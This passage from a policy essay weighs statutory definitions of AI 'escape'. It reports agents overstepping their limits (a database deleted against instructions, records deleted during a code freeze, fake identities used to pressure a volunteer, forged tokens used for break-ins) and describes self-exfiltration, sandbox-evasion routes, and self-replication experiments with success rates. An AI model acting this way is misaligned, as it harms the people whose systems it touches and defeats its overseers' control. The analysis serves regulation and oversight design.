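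Company policy is a fourth source of permission, but the agent may never see it. For example, an engineering handbook can require a person to approve each deployment while the agent's prompt contains nothing about approval.

Finally, people often do not say what an agent may and may not do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026, with internet access deliberately switched on so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the exercise. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 created fake online identities to pressure a volunteer on a software project into accepting malicious code. The institute had not specifically told the agents not to misuse the connection or deceive people, because it had not thought such instructions clearly necessary. It calls the behaviour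 "unsanctioned", and few people would disagree, but it is hard to identify the permission that the agents exceeded.

### When permissions conflict

These sources of permission often conflict, and the conflicts resemble court disputes over human employees. In *Van Buren*, a police officer used valid credentials for a forbidden purpose. The agents in case A similarly built their message board with shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing software. If purpose is irrelevant, building the message board was authorized.

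A database deletion in April 2026 is harder to classify. According to public reports summarised in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a software company, ran into a login problem and searched the company's code for a way round it. It found a token that was created for managing web domains but also allowed its holder to delete stored data. Despite an instruction not to touch the live systems, the agent used the token to delete the company's live database and the backups, in nine seconds by the founder's account. Van Buren's department had given him his login, but PocketOS had merely left this token where the agent could read it. A statute could deal with such cases by providing that a credential authorizes only the person or agent it was issued to.

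In *Citrin*, the court derived an employee's permission from his role as the company's agent. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, quotes the general rule of agency law, under which authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The rule works for a human assistant, who knows that being sent to buy stamps doesn't authorize stealing them, but it works badly in a hacking exercise, because almost any intrusion looks incidental when the objective is to break into something. In case B, Claude Opus 4.7 treated a real company as a permitted target partly because it could reach the company from the exercise network. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. A clear statement of scope would therefore have helped prevent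 the breach as well as classify it.

Anthropic's rule for its checker is the opposite of the agency rule, but it would be too strict for a statute because an agent makes hundreds of choices that nobody has mentioned, such as which file to open first. Anthropic recognises this and lets the agent read files and edit the user's project without consulting the checker.

Permission can also end during a task. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin declared a code freeze on a project he was building with Replit's coding agent, meaning that nobody was allowed to change the software. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* collects reports that the agent nevertheless deleted records on roughly 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The freeze ended the agent's permission to make changes but not its technical access to the data. Under *Brekka*, which put the burden of ending access on the employer,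 a company could argue that the agent was still authorized.

Withdrawal is more complicated when several people have given permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes one design that keeps access to a shared agent open while at least one independent chain of authorization remains valid. This is sensible engineering, since one team's departure shouldn't disable a tool that another team needs. But in a statute, the same rule could mean that a manager's order to stop had no effect until every other manager agreed.

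### Whose permission counts

The clause refers to authorization from "the developer or operator". If either one's permission is enough, a customer can authorize what the developer has forbidden. In auto mode, for example, the checker is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, but a user who wants to send them can switch to another mode. A workable order of priority would let the developer set the outer limit, the operator narrow it, and the user narrow it further. Then a user's request could never authorize a forbidden act, and a developer that wanted to leave the choice to its customers would have to say so.

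The owner of the target computer may also object. The trial judge in Amazon's case against Perplexity required permission from both the user and the platform, a standard that *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) calls conjunctive. On appeal, Judge Smith left open whether both are needed (*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). *Delegation Rights* (2026) points out that technical protocols can make permission narrow and revocable, but can't determine whether a user's permission should prevail over a platform's objection.

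Wu would side with the user. His proposal would presume that an AI company whose agent is running a user's errand shares the user's authorization, until the company starts using the session for its own ends. He treats a technical block on a particular agent as "a terms-of-service limit dressed in code". The presumption is attractive for shopping, where the user has an account and plainly wants the purchase. But computer-crime law would then give a website little help in keeping out software it had good reason to distrust.

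A definition of escape can and should avoid this dispute. If the target owner's refusal were enough to make access an escape, Amazon could turn a shopping assistant into an escaped AI by sending a letter that denied it access, and regulators would receive reports about retail competition. If only the developer's and operator's permission counts, a company could order its agent to break into a rival's computers and the break-in would not be an escape. That result is right, though it sounds alarming, because the agent would have followed its instructions and the company would have committed an ordinary computer crime.

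The owner's position should matter only when the developer and operator have been silent. In that case, the statute could let an agent use whatever is open to the public but not enter a system that requires a credential nobody gave it. The definition would then cover the intrusions into password-protected systems in case B, but not the worst behaviour in the AISI tests. Those tests involved GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can open an account. GitHub confirmed that the agents had violated its terms of service, but *Drew* shows the danger of relying on such terms. The most troubling act was lying to a person, which a definition based on access does not cover.

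The statute also has to specify whether an agent can give permission. In case A, an agent treated another agent's "GO" as authorization. The same confusion can arise in routine work when one agent delegates to another. Anthropic explains that the second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally appear, so every task looks fully authorized. Anthropic's checker therefore reviews the task when the first agent delegates it. A statute could require authorization to start with a person and prohibit an agent from passing on more authority than it received.

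### Enforced controls or written instructions

Even with those gaps filled, a legislature has to choose what can make access unauthorized. A technical version of the clause would add this sentence:

> Access is without authorization only if the AI system got past a control that the developer or operator had in force, such as a password, an access rule or a network block.

An instruction version would go further:

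> Access is also without authorization if it was contrary to a written instruction or policy that applied to the AI system.

The best argument for the technical version comes from insurance. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* proposes the CER framework, in which an assessor scores the control boundary, evidence reconstruction and insurance response from 0 to 3 each. For the control boundary, the assessor gives credit for limits that a login system, an access rule or the surrounding software enforces. Human review counts as partial evidence. A prohibition that exists only in a prompt or a policy is "not a control boundary" if the agent can still take the prohibited action, and it scores zero. The paper gives PocketOS and Replit zero for this reason.

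The technical version has advantages in court. An access rule or a firewall log does not depend on anyone's memory, and a regulator can examine it without interpreting a conversation. Developers can also tell in advance which events the definition covers.

However, the clause needs two changes. First, it should let an instruction grant authorization, even though an instruction cannot take authorization away. In case C, the model got past a network restriction because Anthropic had told it to, and that exit would be an escape if instructions never counted. Second, the clause should say that a credential obtained by defeating a control gives no authorization. On 26 June, agents in case A submitted a forged token to OpenAI's package service, which mistakenly returned a genuine one with administrator rights. Every later command that used the genuine token therefore carried a valid credential.

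No such repair covers case G, in which an agent with valid credentials started an unmonitored copy of a model. The technical version also rewards careless developers. If a developer gives its agent administrator access to every system, the agent has no controls to defeat, so nothing it does inside those systems can count as an escape. The CER paper anticipates a related problem, which is that companies have an incentive to "document only enforceable controls" once insurers rely on the scores.

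Supporters of the instruction version can reply that CER is right for insurers, who want to know whether the company could have stopped the agent. A definition based on permission depends instead on whether anybody allowed the act, and an instruction is good evidence that nobody did. A "staff only" sign won't stop a customer from opening the door, but it shows that the shop had not invited customers in. The CER paper itself lists system prompts and policy versions among the records to keep after a loss, because they help show what the limits were and whether the system departed from them.

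This reply is convincing for case G, where the rule was specific and the agent plainly broke it. A regulator could treat the broken rule as proof that the deployment was unauthorized, and the lack of enforcement as proof that the developer contained its agent badly.

The reply is much weaker for ordinary prompts. If a user tells an agent to edit one file and it edits two, it has accessed data contrary to a written instruction, which is an escape under the instruction version. More serious disobedience is also fairly common. Anthropic graded coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting live database records, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate across all sessions is presumably far lower, but if an agency received a report of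 each such event, most of the reports would be about damage to customers' databases.

A statement can be even harder to classify when it isn't phrased as an instruction. The prompts in case B stated that the models had no internet access. A lawyer could reasonably read that as either a prohibition on using the internet or a mistaken description of the equipment. This ambiguity is a serious defect in a clause that might carry a penalty.

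A drafter could narrow the instruction version by counting only instructions from the developer or operator that identify a particular system, kind of data or act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* also discusses a proposal to translate permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can review. A legislature could require this translation for a short list of dangerous acts, such as starting a new copy of a model or moving its weights. The approval rule in case G would then have been an enforced control, and the agent would have had to defeat it.

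### The eight cases

The table applies both versions as written above, with the two repairs to the technical version but without the default rule for silence.

| Case | Technical version | Instruction version | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. OpenAI and Hugging Face | Escape | Escape | The agents got past network controls and ignored the instruction to use only the intended flaw |
| B. Anthropic's four incidents | Not an escape | Unclear | The connection was open, and the prompt described the environment without expressly forbidding anything |
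| C. Mythos Preview's email | Not an escape | Exit: not an escape. Posts: unclear | Anthropic ordered the exit, but its instruction did not mention the posts |
| D. ROME | Unclear | Unclear | The firewall raised alarms, but the developers report neither what it blocked nor any rule against mining |
| E. Self-exfiltration | Escape | Escape | The agent bypassed the transfer block and broke the instruction not to move the weights |
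| F. Theft | Not an escape | Not an escape | A person copied the weights |
| G. Unapproved internal copy | Not an escape | Escape | The agent's credentials were valid, but it broke the approval rule |
| H. Instructed backup | Not an escape | Not an escape | An engineer ordered the copy |

The instruction version covers more because it includes case G, and the default rule for silence would add case B to either version. The technical version is more precise because it excludes everyday disobedience, which would overwhelm a reporting system. It is also easier to prove that an agent's conduct meets the technical version. Under the instruction version, a developer that keeps its prompts can prove what it told an agent, but the parties may still disagree about what the words meant.

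A developer can keep its agent's actions from counting as escapes by granting broad access under the technical version, or by writing few rules under the instruction version. Any definition based purely on permission lets the developer set the extent of its own obligations, because the developer decides what its agent may do. The technical version is still the safer basis for a criminal penalty, where fair notice matters most. The narrowed instruction version is better for a reporting duty, provided that the law also prescribes a few limits that every developer must impose.

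## Definitions built on a sandbox boundary

A legislature that prescribes limits for every developer could use those limits as the definition itself. A court would then ask where the AI system was supposed to stay, and would have less need to ask who had permitted what. The simplest version is one sentence:

> An AI system escapes when it acts outside the environment its developer set for it.

This is close to the ordinary meaning of the word, and it fits case A. It also excludes most everyday disobedience, because an agent that edits more files than it should is still inside the sandbox. But the definition is hard to apply because an AI system's environment is rarely a single place with a single boundary.

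### The layers of a sandbox

Engineers usually build a sandbox from several kinds of barrier:

- Process: the operating system decides which files and other programs a running program may touch.
- Container or virtual machine: a container gives programs their own view of files and the network, but shares the core of the host computer's operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, so a program inside it usually has more to defeat before it reaches the host.
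- Network exit: a firewall or an intermediary server decides which outside addresses a machine may contact.
- Credentials: an agent locked inside a virtual machine can still delete a distant database if it holds the right key.
- Physical link: if no cable or radio connects a group of computers to the outside, a software flaw alone can't open an ordinary network route.

Engineers nest these barriers because any one can fail, and because different parts of a system need different permissions. For example, an agent may need to install software, while the machine that hosts it needs to reach the company's storage.

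The agents in case A crossed several of these layers on different dates, so a statute that refers only to "the sandbox" would leave OpenAI and a regulator to argue about which crossing was the escape.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter arrangement, meant to protect AI models against the most capable state attackers. The outer network has no connection to any external network. Inside it are "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that hold the most sensitive models. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. Research experiments conducted by AI models run in confined environments outside the enclaves.

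Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one million bits per second, copying them out would take about 93 days, but sending a 10-kilobyte email would take less than a tenth of a second. A limit that is very effective against self-exfiltration may therefore do almost nothing to stop messages, and only the gap around the outer network would block them.

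Writing this standard into a definition of escape would be a mistake because it is a preliminary draft, it might make training across several sites infeasible, and its first version contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. But drafters can use its idea, taken from existing US government security controls, that a system should connect to the outside only through "managed interfaces". A developer can describe the boundary as a list of these interfaces, and anything that leaves by another route has crossed it.

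### How biosafety law defines a release

The law already deals with nested barriers in laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. The US select agent regulations apply to a list of pathogens and toxins that includes Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Under 42 CFR 73.19(b), a laboratory must immediately notify the authorities of a release that exposes a worker or occurs "outside of the primary barriers of the biocontainment area". A primary barrier is the innermost one, such as the safety cabinet in which a scientist opens a sample. The laboratory must report the release even if nobody falls ill and the organism stays in the building.

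The laboratory then fills in APHIS/CDC's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft of a Select Agent or Toxin*, which has separate boxes for a release outside primary containment, beyond a secondary barrier such as the laboratory, and outside all of the facility's barriers. The laboratory also reports whether the release threatened anyone's health. An AI incident form could likewise record how far a system got, so legislators would not have to choose one layer as the only one that matters.

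This rule produces a manageable number of reports. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the scheme, received 273 reports of releases. It agreed with the laboratories that 42 of them carried little or no risk of exposing a worker. The other 231 involved exposure, and laboratories provided medical monitoring, treatment or similar services to 945 people. No one became ill. If the regulations required reports only after an injury, as the state AI laws do for stolen weights, the program would have received none of these reports.

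The EU's Directive 2009/41/EC, on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, is narrower. It requires a user to inform the authorities immediately of an "accident", meaning a significant and unintended release that could present an immediate or delayed hazard to health or the environment. The release need not have caused harm, but the user has to judge whether it was significant and whether it could be hazardous. These conditions exclude trivial spills, but in an AI law each would give a developer a reason not to report, at the moment when it knew least about what its agent had done.

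The comparison with biosafety fails in several ways. There is no legitimate reason to let a pathogen out of its cabinet, but an AI agent is useful largely because it can send things out and act on other computers. A pathogen or toxin also has to reach people to hurt them, whereas the agents in case A broke into Hugging Face while their weights, as far as anyone has reported, stayed on OpenAI's machines. Inspectors know what a safety cabinet should look like, but a sandbox is whatever the developer has configured. Finally, an AI agent, unlike a pathogen, can look for flaws in its containment, so a successful test of a sandbox is weak evidence that it will hold a more capable model.

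Biosafety law is therefore a good guide for training and testing, when a developer intends to keep the AI system contained, but a poor one for a shopping assistant that is supposed to browse the web.

### A door left open

The models in case B reached the internet through a connection that a misconfiguration had left open. If the law uses the boundary that actually existed, this was not an escape, because no barrier blocked the connection. This reading resembles the gates-up-or-down test in computer-crime law, and it has some merit when a person might go to prison. In a reporting law, it would reward careless developers, as the technical version of the permission definition does.

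Biosafety law treats an organism as released if it gets out of containment, even through a cabinet left open. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), a rule proposed in January of that year, would have made this explicit by defining "release" to include a failure of containment equipment "such that it is reasonably anticipated" that an agent or toxin got out, as well as a failure of safety procedures with the same likely result. CDC's final rule that December updated the list of agents but left the other changes for separate action, so this wording is a drafting model and not yet law.

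A second advantage of the proposal is that the laboratory doesn't have to prove that anything passed through the failed barrier. An AI law could similarly require a report if a firewall was off for a week while a capable agent was running and a crossing was likely, even if the logs were incomplete. The drafter should keep "reasonably anticipated" rather than use "possible", because almost any misconfiguration makes a crossing possible.

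The intended boundary should therefore govern, but a developer can misstate its intentions afterwards. A company whose agent reached the internet without permission could claim that it had meant to allow this. The UK AI Security Institute did mean to allow internet access in its July tests, and an open connection looks much the same whether or not it was intended. It may also be unclear whose intention counts, since an outside partner built the exercises in case B. A record of the intended boundary made before the run would help with both problems, as long as the developer is responsible for it even when a contractor builds the environment.

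A sandbox can also block something the developer meant to allow. Suppose a firewall blocks a software library by mistake, and an agent finds another route to it. The agent has reached only a place the developer meant to let it reach, so whether it has escaped depends on whether the developer also restricted the route. This is another reason to write down both the permitted destinations and the permitted routes.

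### Messages, scripts and subagents

The word "acts" in the one-sentence definition needs to be more precise. A drafter might limit it to running code on an outside machine, which would cover the commands on Hugging Face's servers but not the email in case C. The distinction between messages and code is also hard to maintain, because a message can delete a database if the program receiving it treats it as a command. The package that Mythos 5 uploaded in case B was only a file until other systems installed it.

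It makes more sense to distinguish between routes than to count every message as an escape, because every answer a chatbot gives leaves its sandbox, and even a weight enclave has to send out results. Output that leaves by a listed exit for a listed destination is ordinary use, and anything else that leaves is a crossing, whether it is an email, a file or a command. The message board in case A would then count as a crossing, because OpenAI had provided the package service only for installing software.

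A list of exits should also limit the kind and amount of data that may leave through each one. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which an attacker extracts data by combining individually authorized operations. Without such limits, an agent could send out a model's weights in thousands of small, permitted messages while using only approved exits.

A rule about routes also does not cover harmful acts that use a permitted route. Mythos 5's use of fake identities in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, however troubling, was an escape under such a rule only if the institute had limited which sites or functions its agents could use.

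An agent can also leave a script (a short program that carries out a set task) on an outside computer, where it can keep running after the developer has shut the model down. The script need not contain any AI. If the definition requires "the AI system" to act, a court could find that the escape ended at the shutdown, even if the script kept copying files.

Subagents, which are agents that another agent starts and directs, cause a similar problem. An escaped agent with a stolen key might use another company's model to continue its work, so that the original developer's model was no longer doing anything outside the sandbox. The definition should cover anything the AI system starts or directs, and should treat the escape as continuing until someone stops it. This wording rightly excludes software that an agent wrote and a person then chose to run, because much ordinary software now fits that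 description.

### The developer that draws no boundary

Any definition of this kind has a loophole, because under it a developer that sets no boundary can never have an escape. Recording an agent's environment as "the internet" in the paperwork has nearly the same effect.

A demanding definition of "sandbox", such as the one in *AI Sandboxes*, would widen the loophole. A developer could argue that its badly built environment did not meet the definition, so no escape had occurred.

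The natural remedy is a duty to document the boundary before the system runs. The select agent regulations show how to make such a duty more than paperwork. They require the containment procedures in a laboratory's biosafety plan to be "sufficient to contain" the organism. This requirement is especially important because without it a laboratory could comply by writing down whatever it already did. The laboratory must also test the plan in a drill or exercise at least once a year, record who enters the area and keep its records for three years, and inspectors can arrive without notice.

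For AI, the records should show both the boundary the developer intended and the one that existed. *AI Sandboxes* tells reviewers to examine matters such as network separation and the scope of credentials, and its list of evidence includes a network diagram, firewall rules and access records. It also says each control needs a configuration and activation record, so that a reviewer can establish which boundary the control defended during a particular run. In case B, comparing the intended boundary in the network diagram with the actual one in the activation record should have exposed the open connection without anyone having to work out what Claude believed.

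The paper also warns that controls can fail together if they depend on the same compromised source of authority. Agents in case A gained administrator control of the package service, so records stored only there would have been poor evidence of what the service had blocked. A developer has to keep the records somewhere the agent cannot change them.

A developer could still document a very wide boundary, so the law also needs a minimum standard for risky work. When a developer tests a model's hacking ability, for example, the law could exclude other people's computers from the permitted environment, except for named services that the test needs. If the developer has recorded nothing, a default rule could limit the environment to the computers and accounts that a person assigned to the system for that task. A developer that wants to give its agent wider access would then have a good reason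 to document it.

A duty to document also gives developers an incentive to record as few inner layers as possible, since each recorded layer is another boundary that an agent could cross. The law can reduce this incentive by requiring developers to log every crossing but report only some. The reportable crossings could be those that pass the outermost recorded boundary or reach machines storing weights or running safety monitors.

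The burden would be reasonable if one record could cover many runs, since a large developer has too many to write a separate plan for each. Most developers already describe their test environments in configuration files, and a dated copy of one of these files could cover thousands of runs. The developer could also give a regulator a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change without disclosing the contents.

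Requiring an agency to approve each boundary in advance would be much harder. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had only 230 registered organisations but approved 960 amendments that needed its review. AI companies presumably change their networks far more often than laboratories change their rooms.

### A clause and the eight cases

A fuller version of the definition might read:

> 1. An AI system escapes when it, or anything it starts or directs, (a) goes outside its recorded environment to run code, use an account, or obtain or change data, or (b) sends information out of that environment by a route that the record does not allow.
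> 2. The recorded environment consists of the computers, accounts, destinations and routes that the developer listed before the system began to run. If the developer made no list, the environment consists only of the computers and accounts that a person assigned to the system for the task.
> 3. A missing, faulty or inactive control does not enlarge the environment.
> 4. An act is not an escape if a person entitled to change the record specifically ordered it.

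The table assumes that the developers' records would have matched the boundaries they have since described. If a developer has described none, the table uses the default in paragraph 2.

| Case | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. OpenAI and Hugging Face | Escape | The agents used the package service to exchange messages, then reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems |
| B. Anthropic's four incidents | Escape | The real organisations were outside the exercises, and the open connection did not enlarge the environment |
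| C. Mythos Preview's email | Exit: not an escape. Posts: escape | Anthropic ordered the model to get out and contact a researcher, but did not order the posts |
| D. ROME | Escape | The agent connected to an outside server that nobody had assigned to it; mining on the training machines would not have been enough |
| E. Self-exfiltration | Escape | The agent sent the weights to an outside server by a forbidden route |
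| F. Theft | Not an escape | A person copied the weights |
| G. Unapproved internal copy | Unclear | The agent stayed on machines it was allowed to use, but nobody had assigned any machines to the new copy |
| H. Instructed backup | Not an escape | An engineer ordered the copy, assuming the engineer was entitled to do so |

Case G shows the weakness of defining escape by place, because the operations agent never left its environment. A regulator could argue that the new copy is a separate AI system and that, since nobody assigned it any computers, everything it does is outside its environment. The company could reasonably reply that a program can't escape from an environment it never had. A legislature that wants to cover case G should add a sentence stating that a copy of a model running without a recorded environment has escaped. A stricter boundary might also help. Thiergart and colleagues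 call for two people to authorize critical operations involving the most sensitive models. If starting a copy counted as critical, the approval rule in case G could become a barrier the agent would have to defeat.

The boundary definition has better coverage than the technical version of the permission definition because it includes cases B and D and the posts in case C. It would also cover the 20 visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October, if the test's record listed only the practice form. It misses harmful conduct inside a wide environment.

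The precision of a definition based on a sandbox boundary depends on how the developer uses the system. In training and testing, a developer can list the permitted destinations and know in advance what would count as an escape. If a product browses the open web, ordinary browsing would count as thousands of escapes under a short list, and almost nothing would count as an escape under a list that included the whole web.

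The definition's greatest strength is provability, because a regulator can compare a dated list with a network log and doesn't need to know what the model believed or exactly what a prompt meant. Paragraph 4 still requires some interpretation, because people may disagree about what an order specifically covered.

The definition is very easy to game without the duty to document, the minimum standard and the default rule, so a legislature should enact all three with it. Even then, the definition is better suited to reporting requirements than to punishment. Under paragraph 3, a system can escape by a route that its developer left open by accident, and an engineer should not face prison merely because that happened. A criminal clause would need to target something the engineer did, such as knowingly running a dangerous test without the required barriers.

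## Definitions built on copying the weights

Under a boundary definition, an email and a stolen model are the same kind of event if both left by a forbidden route. A legislature that worries mainly about a model nobody can switch off could ignore routes and ask only where the weights are:

> An AI model escapes when a copy of its weights comes to exist in a place its developer does not control.

A definition based on copying the weights appeals to drafters because weights are a file, and whether a file is on a particular server doesn't depend on what anyone permitted or what the model believed. Legislators also already have the vocabulary, because SB 53 defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model" that training adjusts and that helps turn inputs into outputs. And the file is so large that moving it over a network usually leaves a record.

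### How long a copy takes

The size of the file depends on how many weights the model has and how many bits each weight takes up. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with about 122 billion weights, copy itself to other machines. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the model's file would be 244 gigabytes. A connection that carries one gigabit per second moves 125 megabytes per second, so the transfer would take 1,952 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

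Engineers can also round each weight to fewer bits, which usually reduces quality modestly. The last column below uses the same limit of one million bits per second as the earlier weight enclave example.

| Bits per weight | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 244 GB | 33 minutes | 22.6 days |
| 8 | 122 GB | 16 minutes | 11.3 days |
| 4 | 61 GB | 8 minutes | 5.6 days |

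The 4-bit file is a quarter the size of the 16-bit file but still contains every weight, and many people run models in this form. The 16-bit file would not have fitted in the 160 gigabytes of memory on the two chips that Air and colleagues used for this model.

A statute should therefore avoid thresholds in bytes. A duty to report "transfers above 200 gigabytes" would cover the first file in the table but not the other two. Compression also weakens technical safeguards. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to set the outbound limit according to the model's size, but a limit chosen for the 16-bit file gives defenders only a quarter of the expected time to stop a 4-bit copy. For this reason, Brown, Rivera and colleagues study weight theft in which compression is the thief's main tool.

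A network log also can't record a drive that someone carries out in a bag. Thiergart and colleagues would move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, so even a very secure developer would have a route that depends on people checking what they carry.

### What counts as a copy

A definition based on copying the weights has to use the destination to distinguish an escape from ordinary use, because a large developer constantly copies weights from storage into the chips' memory just to run its models.

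The state laws and the July FRONTIER Act also cover access without copying. A better rule would leave access out of the definition but require a report when an intruder had access and a copy was reasonably likely. A developer can end access by changing its keys, but it can't end someone else's possession of a copy. Including access would also make the definition depend on what an intruder could have opened. In case A, according to OpenAI, the agents that took over a research cluster also reached some of the company's cloud secrets, and a lawyer could argue for months about whether those secrets would have given access to any weights. The reporting requirement would still be useful because an intruder who can read a file can normally copy it, and the logs may be too poor to show whether that happened.

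Drafters must also decide how much of a model has to be copied for the definition to apply. SB 53 doesn't settle this, because it defines a model weight as a single number and a model has billions of them. If the rule required every weight, a thief could evade it by leaving one out. A percentage is better, provided that it counts weights rather than bytes, but any figure would be arbitrary. The most sensible test is whether whoever holds the material could run the model, or something with substantially the same capabilities. The developer doesn't need to find the missing copy to apply this test, because it can take the same portion of its own weights and test what it can do with them.

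The test should add up separate transfers. OpenAI reports that in case A, an agent downloaded a 16-megabyte private archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Weights are thousands of times larger, but the method would be the same.

Altered copies are harder to identify. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) can change every weight slightly, so a fine-tuned copy may not match the original number for number. It is still the developer's model for any purpose a regulator would care about, so the functional test should include it. The test should also include small files that complete a public model. A developer that fine-tunes an open-weight model can store only its changes to the weights, and a thief who takes that file can download the rest.

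Distillation should fall outside the definition, since it trains a new model on an existing model's outputs without moving any weights. Thiergart and colleagues treat outputs as assets to protect partly because a rival could use them for distillation. But every paying customer receives outputs, and if distillation counted as escape, a commercial dispute over how a customer used them would be treated as an emergency. Excluding distillation does mean that a definition based on weights would not cover an agent that secretly trained a successor on outside machines from its own outputs. A boundary definition would cover this if those machines were outside the agent's recorded environment.

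### Rented machines and published weights

Many developers rent computers from cloud companies, so "a place its developer does not control" can't mean a building the developer doesn't own. If it did, a large share of the industry's models would already count as escaped, and so would the backup in case H.

Control should mean that the developer can both block the use of a copy and delete it. A cloud company's staff can still physically access the machines, but encryption reduces what they can do if only the developer holds the keys. A thief who takes an encrypted file without the key has some of the developer's data but not yet a usable model.

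Suppose the agent in case E had rented its outside server through the developer's corporate account. The developer would be the customer on paper, but the agent would have set the passwords, and nobody at the company would know the server existed. The statutory test should be who holds working credentials, which would make this an escape until the developer recovered the server. Whether the developer remembers a copy should not matter. On 29 July, OpenAI found a forgotten version of its research model on its own systems, and it would be absurd to treat every misplaced backup as an escape.

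Published weights need an exception, since their developer gave up control on purpose. But the exception would exclude some cases of AI programs copying themselves to hacked machines. In experiments by Air and colleagues, agents usually copied the weights directly from the machine they were running on, but some noticed that the model was public and downloaded it from Hugging Face instead, though nobody had suggested this. Both methods put a working copy on a hacked machine, but in the second, no weights left the first machine. A definition based on weights can't sensibly cover either method for an open model, so a legislature worried about AI programs that spread between computers has to rely on a boundary definition or on ordinary hacking law.

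### Theft and self-exfiltration

Most of the statutory wording on weights doesn't distinguish theft from self-exfiltration. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act don't specify an actor, and the EU Code of Practice puts the "self" of "self-exfiltration" in brackets.

One good reason for this is that a developer usually learns that weights have left before it learns who took them, so a duty that depended on who took them would start too late. The defences are also similar. Thiergart and colleagues class a model that exfiltrates itself as a distinct kind of insider threat, but say that protection against it overlaps substantially with protection against foreign states. Some events are also both theft and self-exfiltration, as when an outsider tricks an agent into sending the weights.

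The case for separating theft from self-exfiltration is that they call for different responses. After a theft, the developer's own copies of the model are no more dangerous than before. After self-exfiltration, every running copy is suspect, because they all have the same weights and may do the same thing given the chance. OpenAI acted on similar reasoning in case A when it stopped all training and use of the internal research model and models derived from it on 25 July, though no weights had been reported missing. A regulator would want the power to require this after self-exfiltration, but would have little reason to use it after a theft. The search for the missing copy would also differ, since a thief can be arrested, and a foreign intelligence service that has gone to great lengths to get a model has strong reasons to keep it secret.

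Each argument is right about a different stage. The duty to file a first report should depend only on whether the weights were taken. A later report should state whether a person, an AI system or both took them, and only the duty to stop other copies should depend on the answer. The law could require a developer that doesn't yet know the answer to treat the event as self-exfiltration for a short period, which would encourage the developer to find out.

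### Whether models can do this

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that broke self-replication into smaller skills. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the tasks included opening a cloud account, passing a simple identity check, moving weights past security measures of various strengths, and deploying copies that could repeat the process. Air and colleagues report that on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The institute scored each skill separately, so the results don't show whether any model could carry out the whole sequence.

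Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the whole sequence in a paper published in May 2026. They put an agent on one machine and a website with a single known type of security flaw on another. They prompted the agent to break in, find login details, and install a working copy of a model along with the software that runs it as an agent. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models can't do this because their weights stay on their developers' servers, so they copied Qwen's.

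The published success rates leave out runs in which the model refused. The last column puts them back.

| Model | Weights copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
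| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

In a further experiment, the researchers gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and the copies went on to Finland and then India. The three steps took a total of 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help, before the researchers ended the test. A 15-day reporting deadline looks very long by comparison.

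These experiments measured ability, not inclination, because the prompt told the models what to do. The evidence on inclination is older and weaker. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which frontier models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after being told they would be replaced. They also cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under pressure when they had access to a suitable group of machines.

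The targets were also easy, because each had one flaw and no defenders, and nothing blocked the agent's access to the weights it was copying. That is less reassuring than it was in May, because two months later the agents in case A broke into working systems at two companies. Anthropic reported that in case B, Claude Mythos 5 looked for money online, trying payment credentials and searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It did this to complete its exercise, not to run a copy of itself, but obtaining resources is one of the skills in RepliBench.

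No published result shows a leading company's model getting its own weights past that company's defences. In case C, for instance, Anthropic's system card reported no sign that the model could reach its own weights.

Developers disagree with some other researchers about how seriously to take this ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes self-replication among the frontier risks it assesses. But Air and colleagues point out that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the capability thresholds that trigger its stricter security standard, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. The companies may have sound reasons for these changes, but the changes show that voluntary policies are a poor substitute for a legal duty.

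### Whether it has happened

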